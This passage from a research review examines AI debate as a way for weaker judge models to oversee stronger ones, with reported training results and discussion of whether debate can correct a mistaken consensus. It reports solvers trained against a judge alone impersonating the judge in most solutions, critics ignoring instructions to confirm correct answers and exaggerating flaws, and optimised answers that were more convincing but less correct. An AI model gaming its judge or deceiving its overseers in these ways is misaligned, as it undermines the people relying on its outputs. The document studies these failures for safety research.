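Discussion after the debate raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given each panel's members opposing beliefs. Different models that had all learned the same mistaken doctrine might start on the same side, and discussion would then correct fewer of their errors.

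### What training the debaters does

Rewarding debaters for winning might reduce the imbalance by teaching them to find better arguments for either side, or increase it by teaching them what the judge already likes. The 2026 studies mostly measure whether a critic helps a weak judge recognise a correct solution, rather than how these rewards affect the imbalance.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics. The weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained one solver without a critic and another using the true answers:

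| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell as training continued. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions from the solver trained without a critic contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. The solver trained with a critic did not start doing this.

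The critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The reward for winning overrode the instruction, so a rule requiring accuracy may also stop working once training begins. In a commentary on the study, Kenton and colleagues describe critics writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They attribute the critic's advantage partly to the fact that it sees the solution before replying. They accept that a critic may lie because, after training, they use only the solver's first answer.

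An extra reply can help when the judge is weaker. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, letting the solver answer the critic improved the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy. With the normal judge, they found no benefit from the extra reply.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training the models. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged the solution. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which weights its performance on right and wrong solutions equally. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14.0 percentage points for one Qwen pairing and for Gemini, and by 15.7 for Claude Opus. It made no significant difference for the other two pairings.

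Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions, which they endorsed 7.3 to 10.0 points less often in the three successful pairings. The critic could give them something definite to check, such as an input that made a program fail. Later replies made no measurable difference. In the two unsuccessful pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge, the judge tended to summarise the critic's view without checking it.

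Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* used a substitute for training that needs fewer resources. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the ones that did best with the judge. On one set of programming problems, solutions chosen this way without a critic won more often but were less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reduced this problem. Choosing the most effective critiques had no measurable benefit over using typical ones, but the main experiment had only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect.

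These results suggest that a critic can provide much of the protection even without special training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) addresses the danger of training against a judge alone, arguing that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

It also matters whether debaters choose their sides or are assigned them. Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its answer, so a judge that favours a mistaken consensus would reward the solver for choosing the mistaken answer. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time, so they practised arguing both sides. Their fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against the average debater in their sample. Assigning sides might improve weak dissenting arguments, but it would also train the model to defend false claims.

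### Do tasks with checkable answers bear on contested claims?

These experiments provide useful evidence about how debaters exploit a judge, but little about the majority view in the training text. A competition problem may have tempting wrong answers, but usually no large literature defends one of them. The solver and critic can also work out the answer again, while someone debating the cause of ulcers may need observations that nobody has made.

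Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when a task has no objective answer to check. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to tasks that are harder to check. Their condition for success suggests that a mistaken consensus would be particularly difficult to correct. If the critic and the judge have learned the same error, the critic may be no better at recognising it, and debate may not help.

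Even a critic trained with the correct answers may struggle to persuade the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used those answers to reward critics for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critics learned slowly, and the researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent. A judge that had learned the wrong answer from a large literature might be even harder to persuade.

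For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model's answers in place of the true ones to measure progress. This could show whether style or length is fooling the weaker judge. But if the stronger model has learned the same mistaken consensus, a judge who was correctly persuaded to reject it would be marked wrong. Measured accuracy could then rise as the debaters got better at defending the mistake.

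A better experiment for connecting the two kinds of task would keep a checkable answer but use misleading training text. Researchers could train the debaters and the judge on many documents that teach a false mathematical rule and a few that teach the correct one. They could then train the debaters using only the judge's verdicts and check their answers against the correct rule. If accuracy rose, debate would have overcome a majority view that the debaters and the judge had all learned. If the debaters won more often by defending the false rule, the same training would be rewarding the consensus over the truth.
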